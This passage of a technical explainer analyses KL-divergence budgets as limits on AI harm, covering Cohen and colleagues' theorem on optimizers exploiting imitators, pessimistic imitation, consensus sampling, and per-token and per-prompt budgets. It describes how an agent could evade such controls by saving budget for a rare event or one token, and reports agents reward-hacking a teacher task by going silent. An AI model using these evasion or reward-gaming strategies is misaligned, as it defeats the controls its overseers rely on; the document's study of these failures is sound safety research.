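That is a weak guarantee, and even a rough upper limit on the base rate p gives a much more useful one. The maximum permitted probability of harm never falls as p rises, so a developer can use the upper limit in place of p in the exact bound. If the base system gives the new kind of reply at most once in ten thousand replies, a budget of 1 nat permits it in at most 15.5 percent of replies.

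## When the divergence is reversed or the base only imitates a safe policy

Every budget so far has limited KL(Q‖P), which averages over replies drawn from the selected distribution. A limit on KL(P‖Q), which averages over replies drawn from the base, gives the same Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber bounds, but the exact bounds for rare harms are very different. With a budget of 1 nat on KL(P‖Q), a selector can be harmful in 63 percent of its replies even if the base assistant is never harmful.

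Training a model to imitate trustworthy people keeps the reversed divergence small, though few developers would choose to limit that divergence deliberately.

### The bound in the reversed order

Data processing works in either order, so a budget of D nats on KL(P‖Q) implies kl(p‖q) ≤ D. If the base never does harm, p is zero and only the harmless term remains:

kl(0‖q) = ln( 1/(1 − q) ) ≤ D, which means q ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

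The limit is 9.5 percent at 0.1 nats and 63 percent at 1 nat.

A simple mixture reaches it. Let H be any distribution over harmful replies that the base never gives, and let

Q = e^(−D) · P + (1 − e^(−D)) · H.

Every reply that the base can give becomes less likely by the same factor, e^(−D). The logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is therefore D for each of these replies, and its average is also D. This holds for any choice of H, so the harmful replies can be arbitrarily bad.

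The table compares the two orders for a budget of 1 nat.

| Base harm rate | Permitted harm, limit on KL(Q‖P) | Permitted harm, limit on KL(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 63.2% |
| Zero | 0% | 63.2% |

The usual order gives some extra protection against rarer harms, through the logarithm of their base rate. Reversing the order removes this protection, because the average then weights each harmful reply only by its probability under the base. The divergence grows only when the selector makes harmless replies less likely, and it grows by the same amount whatever replaces them.

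The reversed divergence, KL(P‖Q), is infinite if the selector never gives a reply that the base sometimes gives. A finite budget therefore prevents the selector from dropping any of the base's behaviour, but still allows it to add new behaviour.

### What training by prediction controls

Suppose developers trust a group of careful experts, called the demonstrator, whose replies follow a distribution T. The experts can't answer a million queries a day, so the developers train a model to predict their replies and use that model as the base, P.

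Training of this kind minimizes the average of ln(1/P(x)) over replies x that the demonstrator wrote. That average is the entropy of T plus KL(T‖P). The entropy does not depend on the model, so minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the divergence, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains. This divergence is in the reversed order, with the trusted distribution T on the left.

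*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the loss forces the model to cover everything in its training text but never forbids it from giving probability to other text. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) likewise finds that this training puts no direct constraint on the model outside the data. The loss discourages other replies only indirectly, because any probability they receive is taken from the demonstrator's replies, and the effect is weak. If a model is harmful in 1 percent of its replies and the demonstrator never is, the harm adds as little as 0.01 nats to the loss. For a 300-token reply with an entropy of 1 nat per token, the loss would rise from 300 to 300.01 nats.

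Developers could try to minimize KL(P‖T) instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that this requires answers generated by the model itself. It also requires an estimate of how likely the demonstrator would have been to give each answer, and a collection of the demonstrator's writing does not provide that estimate for answers it does not contain.

### Two small divergences that do not add up

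The developers then optimize the imitator P under a KL budget, which produces a distribution Q. The budget keeps KL(Q‖P) small, and good training has made KL(T‖P) small. The developers want to conclude that KL(Q‖T) is also small, because T is the distribution they trust.

Cohen and colleagues show in two lines that this does not follow. Take any ε up to 1. Let the demonstrator never do harm, and let the imitator and the optimized agent both do harm with probability ε/2. Then:

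- KL(Q‖P) is zero, because Q and P are identical.
- KL(T‖P) is ln(1/(1 − ε/2)), which is less than ε.
- KL(Q‖T) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the demonstrator never does.

When ε is 0.1, for instance, the agent does harm 5 percent of the time, even though the imitator's divergence from the demonstrator is only 0.051 nats.

The reason is easiest to see from an identity. Splitting the logarithm of Q(x)/T(x) gives

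KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P) + the average of ln( P(x)/T(x) ) over replies drawn from Q.

The budget controls the first term. The second depends on how much the imitator overestimates the probability of replies that the agent is likely to give, but training only tests the imitator on replies that the demonstrator is likely to give. Optimization can push the agent towards replies where the imitator and demonstrator differ, if those replies score well.

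The agent in the counterexample does not use its KL budget. When an agent does use it, its divergence from the imitator compounds the imitator's error. Suppose the demonstrator T is never harmful and KL(T‖P) is 0.01 nats. By the reversed bound, the imitator P may be harmful in up to about 1 percent of replies. At that base rate, a budget of 1 nat on KL(Q‖P) gives an exact bound of 35.7 percent on the probability that the agent Q is harmful.

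*Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2026) studies a weakened triangle inequality for normal distributions, under which two small divergences in a row imply a small one overall. This result does not cover distributions over texts, which are not normal, and the counterexample needs only two possible outcomes.

### A series of policies, each close to the last

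The divergences also fail to add up when a developer makes many small changes and measures each new version against the previous one. All the divergences are in the usual order, so a harm that is impossible under the original version stays impossible, but a rare harm can quickly become common.

Starting from a base harm rate of one in a million, allow each version a divergence of 0.1 nats from the version before. Applying the exact bound repeatedly gives these limits:

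| Version | Permitted harm |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 7 | 98% |
| 8 | 100% |

The eight budgets add up to 0.8 nats. A single budget of 0.8 nats, measured from the original, permits harm in up to 7.8 percent of replies. But the eighth version can differ from the original by 13.8 nats, even though no single step exceeded 0.1. Each step needs only a small divergence because the previous one has already made the harm more likely.

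According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), developers of language models have almost always measured divergence from the model they started with, while the classical form of proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, measures it from the previous version. Some newer methods move the reference point during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a learner whose reference is periodically reset to its latest version can keep improving until it reaches the optimal reward. A fixed reference prevents this unless the penalty is weak. The analysis covers methods used to train Moonshot's Kimi models.

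Resetting the reference policy between rounds helps when the reward is good but is dangerous when it is bad. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, if every round finds its ideal policy, the i-th round with penalty weight β has the same ideal policy as a single round with weight β/i. In the running example, a reward for harm and a penalty weight of 0.086 produced harm in 9.5 percent of replies. One reset and a second round with the same weight would raise that to 99.99 percent.

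The same paper found that resets worked better in practice than gradually weakening the penalty. It attributes this to the penalty keeping the policy close to a region where the reward model is accurate. But a developer who resets and wants the exact bound to apply must also cap the divergence from the original base.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for harm

The two-line counterexample shows that an imitator can overestimate harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is more worrying because it shows that an ideal imitator must do so in new situations.

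The imitator in the theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more actions and predicts the next action with the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

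The agent tries to maximize some measure of success over a long lifetime while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator within a budget.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened and that takes few bits to describe. One of the paper's examples of an event is that the agent's next action will probably cause an email to reach the White House.
2. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator, and add an instruction: once E has happened, stop predicting the demonstrator and follow a policy that is nearly optimal for the agent's goal. Call the extra length Δ bits. It covers a description of E, a description of the goal, a number that sets how close to optimal the policy must be, and a fixed amount of code for the search.
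3. The altered program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
5. When E happens, the altered programs together have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the nearly optimal policy gives it.

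The likelihood ratio between that policy and the imitator never exceeds 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ bits over the rest of the agent's life, however long. The agent uses KL budget once, when it switches, and afterwards the imitator predicts the new behaviour. In the paper's experiment with a language model, agents exploited a similar effect by learning to say nothing.

Suppose, unrealistically, that Δ were only 20 bits. The imitator would then give the switch a probability of about one in a million, as in the running example. With a budget of 13.9 nats, the agent could follow the policy every time, and with 1 nat it could do so about 9.5 percent of the time. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the agent would need 693 nats to follow the policy every time, and with 1 nat it could do so about 0.15 percent of the time.

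If the true demonstrator has a starting weight of w, a Bayesian imitator gives any sequence of actions at least w times its true probability, so KL(T‖P) is at most ln(1/w) over any length of time. To get this guarantee without knowing which demonstrator is the true one, the imitator also has to give weight to simple alternatives that the data have not ruled out, and this creates the problem.

More training data makes the imitator safer to rely on here only by using up simple events that have not yet happened. This happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching time step one trillion is an event with a very short description, because the number is round. An agent that can wait can copy the imitator exactly until such an event, which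 adds no divergence, and keep its budget for that moment.

The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which no real system can carry out, although Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning that better predictors might move towards. It also assumes that the agent is capable enough to find the nearly optimal policy. The theorem proves only that this policy scores well. The claim that the policy is harmful rests on a separate argument that a powerful agent with an imperfect goal would do best by seizing control of its own reward. A lifetime budget well below Δ would still keep the policy unlikely, but nobody knows how to calculate Δ for a real model.

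The problem requires the optimizer, because someone who only samples from the imitator sees the switch with a probability that may be tiny. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

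One remedy is to use an imitator that never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Then ln(P(x)/T(x)) is never positive, so by the identity above, KL(Q‖T) cannot exceed KL(Q‖P). Any KL budget measured from the imitator therefore also holds for the demonstrator.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) had already presented an imitator with this property. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then uses, for each action, the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns.

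Suppose two models remain, with equal weight, and an assistant faces a situation it has never seen:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| Refuse | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Delete the user's files | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | – | 30% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 70 percent, and the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do the remaining 30 percent of the time. It asks more often when the models disagree more. With a budget of 1 nat measured from the average, an optimizer could delete the files 56 percent of the time. With any finite budget measured from the lowest probabilities instead, it could never delete them.

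Cohen and colleagues describe the change to a pessimistic imitator as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". They prove that every policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator, as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among those the imitator keeps. If that model starts with weight w, it always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, so choosing α a thousand times smaller than w makes this probability at least 99.9 percent.

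The KL budget then bounds the probability of harm as in the earlier sections, with p as the demonstrator's own harm rate. It gives no protection beyond that bound.

An optimizer that has to act every time may have no policy within its budget. In the example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, so any policy that never asks has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. If the models disagree completely, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act, and ideally ask a person, whenever it cannot act within its budget.

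### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also studied the imitator without an optimizer. Most earlier guarantees for imitation limited the average loss in environments that restart after each attempt. Such guarantees can treat a rise in the probability of a bad event from one in a billion to 1 percent much like a rise from 1 to 2 percent. Their "Preserving Unlikeliness" theorem instead limits that probability according to how unlikely the event would have been with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The theorem also allows for mistakes that can't be undone.

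Let p be the probability of the event over t steps if the demonstrator always acts, and q its probability if the imitator acts but sometimes asks the demonstrator to act instead. Let θ be the probability that the imitator asks at a given step. The imitator chooses any given action itself with at most the demonstrator's probability. With probability θ it hands over to the demonstrator, who may choose the same action, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator alone. Over a whole history, the product of these factors is at most e raised to the sum of the θs.

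The theorem therefore needs a limit on how often the imitator asks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of θ³ over all time has a finite average, at most

s = A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of available actions. This average covers all histories, though, and a rare bad event might happen only in histories with unusually many questions. Within those histories the average of the sum could be as high as s/q. That leads to

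ln(q/p) ≤ t^(2/3) · (s/q)^(1/3),

and for extremely small p the limit on q is roughly t² · s / ln³(1/p).

The limit falls in inverse proportion to the cube of log(1/p), while the harm permitted under a fixed KL budget falls only in inverse proportion to log(1/p) itself. Squaring p therefore divides the limit by about eight and the permitted harm by about two. The limit still falls much more slowly than p, and its constant factor is enormous. The result also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

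A toy example in the paper shows how far the theory is from practice. The imitator takes over from a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. There are about half a million possible models of the agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or about 4 percent of the times a client needed a restaurant, and no client ever left.

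If the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum it limits cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. In this example, the theorem limits the probability of a bad event to below 100 percent only if p has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem cannot explain why the imitator behaved well. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they do not know whether better rates are possible.

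### What the remedy costs

The guarantees for the pessimistic imitator require realizability, meaning that one of its models matches the demonstrator exactly. Probably no program models a person exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge this and leave approximate models to later work, though they think it plausible that a good enough approximation would suffice. Someone also has to choose α well below w without knowing w.

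The number of questions the imitator would ask is disputed. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the paper, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a difficult case with N decisions and N models, one of which is correct. On one decision, every wrong model recommends the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model recommends against the right action. The imitator cannot tell in advance which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

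Cohen replied that most wrong models would fail almost immediately, so at first the number of questions would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w. Later, the number depends on the weight of treacherous models relative to the true one. A treacherous model predicts correctly until a moment when an error would do great damage. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano objected that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, for instance if it finds that subroutine by running a short search. If a treacherous model were 100 bits shorter than the true one, its weight would be 2¹⁰⁰ times as large, and a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable.

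Other work suggests that a learner can ask for help less often under stronger assumptions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let an agent transfer what it learns between similar situations. Under standard assumptions for online learning, they prove that the agent's rate of asking for help and its average shortfall in reward both approach zero the longer it runs, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

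Cohen and colleagues have no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator, so they could not test it as a base for a language model. A few separately trained models could replace the full set, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that those few models cover every relevant possibility.

A base that excludes everything the demonstrator might not do also limits what an optimizer can achieve. One reader, replying to a forum post on the paper by Cohen and colleagues, objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another reader argued that people can judge a wider range of results than of methods, and might reward a cure for malaria reached by steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and aim for performance that is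 somewhat better than human and not catastrophic.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that is practical to run. It combines several models, some number s of which are safe, without needing to know which ones. The algorithm draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it gives no reply.

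The chance of a harmful reply is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. This bound has no logarithm, so with R at 10 and an average of one in a million, it is one in 100,000. The drawback is that the method can give no reply when the models disagree. All ten attempts fail 2.8 percent of the time if each succeeds with probability 0.3, but 99 percent of the time if each succeeds with probability 0.001. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because differences in training lead them to word the same answer differently.

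## Budgets over tokens, prompts and repeated outputs

Developers often measure a language model's divergence from the base model per token, but the exact bound requires the divergence of whatever unit can be harmful. If harm is a property of a whole reply, D has to be the total divergence for the whole reply.

### From tokens to whole replies

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the text so far. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore a sum with one term per token. Averaging it over replies drawn from Q gives the chain rule:

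KL(Q‖P) = the average, over replies drawn from Q, of the sum of the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the rule for replies of varying length. For the assistant with three possible replies, suppose the first token decides whether it gives the short answer and, if not, a second token chooses between the long answer and the refusal. The first token accounts for 0.189 of the 0.25 bits and the second for the other 0.061.

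A tiny limit per token can add up to a large budget over a long reply. The table is based on a limit of 0.001 nats per token and a base assistant that gives one harmful reply in a million, regardless of reply length.

| Tokens in the reply | Total budget (nats) | Permitted harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 76.3% |
| 13,816 | 13.8 | 100% |

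A developer who put the per-token figure into the exact bound would get 0.023 percent in every row.

Researchers trying to keep reinforcement learning stable have the same problem, because they train on replies from a slightly outdated copy of the model and need to know how wrong the resulting estimates can be. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens and a KL limit of 0.0001 nats on each. The classical error bound grows with the square of the length and comes to 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's own bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8, which is still too high to guarantee anything in that example.

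In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that many small changes, each within its limit, can still add up to a reply far from what the older copy would have written. An early change also affects every later token. Their method sets stricter limits on early tokens and caps the average divergence of the text so far. It had the best average scores on three years of a mathematics competition among the methods compared.

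### Spending the budget on a few tokens

By the chain rule, the budget limits only the sum of the per-token divergences, so a selector can use all of it on one token. Suppose every harmful reply begins with the same token, which the base samples once in a million times. With a budget of 1 nat, the worst-case distribution raises that token's probability to 9.5 percent. After the first token, it continues exactly as the base would, so the other 999 tokens of a 1,000-token reply add no divergence. The average is then 0.001 nats per token.

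A cap of 0.001 nats on every token would stop this selector, because it could then raise the rare token's probability to only 0.023 percent. The cap helps much less if harm can begin at any token. Suppose the base has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning harmful at each of the 1,000 tokens, so about one reply in a million is harmful, as before. Under the same cap, a selector can raise each chance to about one in 10,500. The reply then turns harmful 9.1 percent of the time, almost as often as a total budget of 1 nat allows.

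Ordinary training also concentrates its changes in a minority of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compares the model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that reinforcement learning had made better at mathematics. It measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions in one version, which was trained without any KL penalty, and at more than 98 percent in the other, which had tighter constraints. The average divergence was highest at the start of a reply.

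The team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small share of the trained model's choices into the base model's text recovered the trained model's accuracy, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's text reduced accuracy to the base level. A few tokens can therefore account for a large change in behaviour, which in this case was an improvement.

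*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) compares several ways to divide a fixed KL budget among tokens. Its method keeps a strong language model from copying copyrighted books by blending that model's next-token probabilities with those of a weaker model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The weaker model is the base, and the blend's KL divergence from it may total at most K over 200 tokens.

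One version gives every token the same allowance. A second lets the strong model write freely until it has used the whole budget, then switches to the weak model. Copying tended to begin early in a reply, where this version does not restrict the strong model. The recommended version carries unused allowance forward, so tokens on which the models agree leave more budget for later ones. It gave the best trade-off between copying and quality. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, it removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying and scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.09 for the weak model alone.

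These budgets were very large compared with those in the running example. The smallest allowance tested, 0.1 nats per token, adds up to 20 nats per reply. With that budget, any event that the weak model produces more than about twice in a billion replies could become certain. The guarantee still provides some protection against copying long passages, because the weak model would almost never reproduce one word for word. If it gives a passage a probability of e^(−200), a budget of 20 nats allows that passage in up to about 10 percent of replies. A budget of 200 nats, or 1 nat per token, allows it in all of them.

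### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested how an agent behaves under a strict total KL budget. The base model was Mixtral-8x7B, which had open weights and was then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation with a student, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges left room for more rewards.

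The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, it chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program then mixed the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's so that the mixture's divergence from Mixtral's distribution equaled that amount. After a token was chosen, the program subtracted the logarithm of its likelihood ratio from the budget.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral, earns 0.5, and takes up very few tokens. With 20 nats, the agent could use enough of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of mutual silence. Once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so staying silent required almost no further divergence. The agent also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more rewards, which again used budget only once. With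 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make the student silent every time, but it used nearly all of its budget trying and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base and 10 nats | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base and 20 nats | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
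| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

By the restriction rule, a budget of 10 nats is enough to make an agent always do something that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. They infer that the agent's KL divergence from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data was larger than its divergence from Mixtral. Their theorem on imitators is based on this gap.

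They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, halving the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of the teacher's replies that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation now came after the switch to silence. They advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

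The experiment had only three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The agents' silence was unhelpful but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The result is good evidence for the narrower claim that an agent can use part of its KL budget once to adopt a simple pattern, then continue it with little further divergence.

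A reader of a forum post about Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool an image classifier. The reader suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. By the data processing inequality, a budget on the whole text already limits the divergence of any summary, so the extra check would help only if developers had a more trustworthy base for the summaries than for the text.

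Cohen and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in July 2025. A later paper, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), trained Llama-3.1-8B to score highly with a judge model based on Qwen3-14B, using KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task well. The trials used KL penalties rather than budgets, so they do not show what a strict cap would have done.

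Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use no KL limit. Their theoretical agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible, so after a long run of good rewards it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, acts in its place. They prove that the agent's own optimizing never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This blocks the strategy of waiting for a simple new event and then using a saved KL budget, but the agent is an idealization that no computer could run exactly.

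### Budgets averaged over prompts

A model's divergence from the base model can be small on average over prompts but large on a few of them. With an average of 0.1 nats, the model can match the base exactly on 99 percent of prompts and diverge by 10 nats on the other 1 percent. If the base harm rate is one in a million on every prompt, the model's harm rate on that 1 percent can then reach 76 percent.

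The exact bound still holds for the overall rate of harm. If we treat the prompt as the first part of the output, it adds nothing to the divergence, because both models receive the same prompts. By the chain rule, the total divergence is then the average over prompts. In the example, the overall rate is 0.76 percent, below the exact bound of 1.2 percent for 0.1 nats.

Giving every prompt the same 0.1 nats would reach that bound, because each additional nat on one prompt permits less extra harm than the one before. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would therefore prefer the model that is harmful three times out of four on some prompts. An average of 0.1 nats also allows a model to be harmful every time on 0.72 percent of prompts, at 13.8 nats each.

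The average also depends on who uses the system. If the affected prompts grow from 1 to 20 percent of use, because new customers send them or attackers have found them, the average divergence rises to 2 nats and the overall rate of harm to 15 percent, even though the model has not changed.

Li and colleagues prove that no function of the average divergence across contexts can bound the largest divergence. If two models differ by 1 nat in one context and are identical in all others, the average goes to zero as that context becomes rarer, but the largest divergence stays at 1 nat.

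An additional assumption can limit how much of the average divergence comes from outputs with very large divergences. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper on training one model to imitate another, adds up the token divergences along each output. It assumes that the average of the square of this sum is at most B times the average of the sum. Outputs whose sum exceeds ten times B can then contribute at most a tenth of the average divergence. In the example with 10 nats on 1 percent of prompts, B would have to be at least 10 nats, a hundred times the average divergence. A developer who could show that the assumption holds with B below 10 nats would rule out that example.

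The more direct remedy is to set a separate limit for every prompt, as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) does in its formulation of reinforcement learning. The guarantee from He and colleagues also holds for every prompt, and their method reduces the budget when a prompt looks like a passage that the strong model has memorized. Bounding the probability of harm on a prompt then requires the base harm rate on that prompt. If an overall rate of one in a million comes entirely from 1 percent of prompts, the rate on those prompts is one in 10,000, and 9.2 nats is enough to make harm certain on them.

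### One budget for many replies, or one for each

The same accounting applies to a series of replies. Suppose the base gives N independent replies, each harmful with probability p. The probability that at least one is harmful is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about N · p for rare harms. If each reply may diverge from the base by up to D nats, the total divergence is at most N · D nats.

Developers can limit the KL divergence of each reply separately or limit only the total. With separate limits, each reply is harmful with at most the permitted probability q, whatever happened earlier, so the chance that at least one of N replies is harmful is at most 1 − (1 − q)^N. With a shared limit, the exact bound applies to the whole series. In the table, the limit is 1 nat per reply and p is one in a million.

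| Replies | Total budget (nats) | At least one harm, separate limits | At least one harm, shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 39.3% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 63.2% | 89.7% |
| 12 | 12 | 69.9% | 100% |

A selector with a shared budget does better because it can choose all the replies in a series together. It can make nearly every harmful series contain just one harmful reply, whereas under separate limits some would contain more than one.

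The maximum expected number of harmful replies is N · q either way, because spreading the budget evenly maximizes it. With 0.001 nats per reply and a million replies, the maximum is about 226, compared with one under the base.

The larger danger of a shared budget is that a selector can save it for one reply. Suppose 1,000 replies share 1 nat. The selector can copy the base for the first 999 and use the whole nat on the last, whose probability of harm can then reach 9.5 percent. A separate limit of 0.001 nats on each reply would cap that probability at 0.023 percent. The difference matters if some replies offer much greater opportunities for harm, for instance when an assistant that normally answers questions can briefly transfer money.

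### How much usefulness a budget buys

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a KL limit as a way to get some use from a powerful but untrusted model. At each step, the system blends this model's probabilities with those of a weaker model considered harmless. It gives the powerful model as much weight as it can while keeping the blend's KL divergence from the weaker model within a cap. By the data processing inequality, this limits how far the system can shift the probabilities of future events from what they would be under the weaker model alone.

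An alternative to a KL budget is to limit how many bits the powerful model may output. That would make ordinary answers almost impossible, because text takes many more bits than the useful information it contains. If a doctor asks which of two drugs to give, the answer contains one bit of information, but a model can convey it far more easily in a dozen tokens than in one. In the proposed system, the weaker model supplies the ordinary language, and the budget limits only how far the powerful model diverges from it.

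The post's main finding is that the permitted probability of catastrophe grows roughly in proportion to the budget and falls only logarithmically as the base rate shrinks. The attainable reward may grow only with the square root of the budget, in which case the permitted probability of catastrophe would grow roughly with the square of the reward.

The square-root limit is easiest to derive when rewards under the base follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole distribution by R raises the average reward by R with the smallest possible KL divergence, R²/(2σ²) nats. A budget of D therefore allows a gain of at most σ · √(2D). Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the square-root limit holds whenever extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. The limit can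 fail for heavy-tailed rewards, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

| KL budget (nats) | Largest gain in average reward | Permitted harm, base rate one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.45σ | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.41σ | 9.5% |
| 10 | 4.47σ | 76.3% |

The columns describe different selectors, and a selector that earns the largest reward may cause no extra harm if reward and harm are unrelated. Still, small budgets look better in the table when the best-case gain is compared with the worst-case harm. Reducing the budget from 1 nat to 0.01 gives up nine tenths of the possible gain but reduces the permitted harm by a factor of about 60.

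It also favours dividing a budget among many rounds, as the post recommends. Suppose 100 rounds offer equal and independent rewards. Spending 1 nat on a single round gains at most 1.41σ, while spending 0.01 nats on each gains up to 14σ in total and raises the permitted chance of at least one harmful round only from 9.5 to 14.6 percent. If the rounds are similar, a separate limit on each one therefore loses little reward for a selector that is trying to be useful. If they differ, it may be worthwhile to carry some unspent budget forward, as He and colleagues found for tokens.

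The author tested the idea only on a toy sequence task. When the base model confidently predicted answers unrelated to the reward, the largest reward available under the budget levelled off well below what the unrestricted model earned. With an untrained base model, which had no such confidence, it approached the maximum for the task. A trusted model can therefore make a system less useful if it confidently predicts answers unrelated to the reward.

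A commenter on the post objected that the logarithm makes the limit too weak. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, making the stabbing certain uses only 27.6 nats. The objection is sound for a budget that large, and even 1 nat permits a stabbing up to 4.3 percent of the time. The commenter proposed letting the powerful model choose only among the safe model's most likely actions, those that together make up 98 percent of its probability. The commenter argued that this would rule out any action the safe model takes less than 1 percent of the time.

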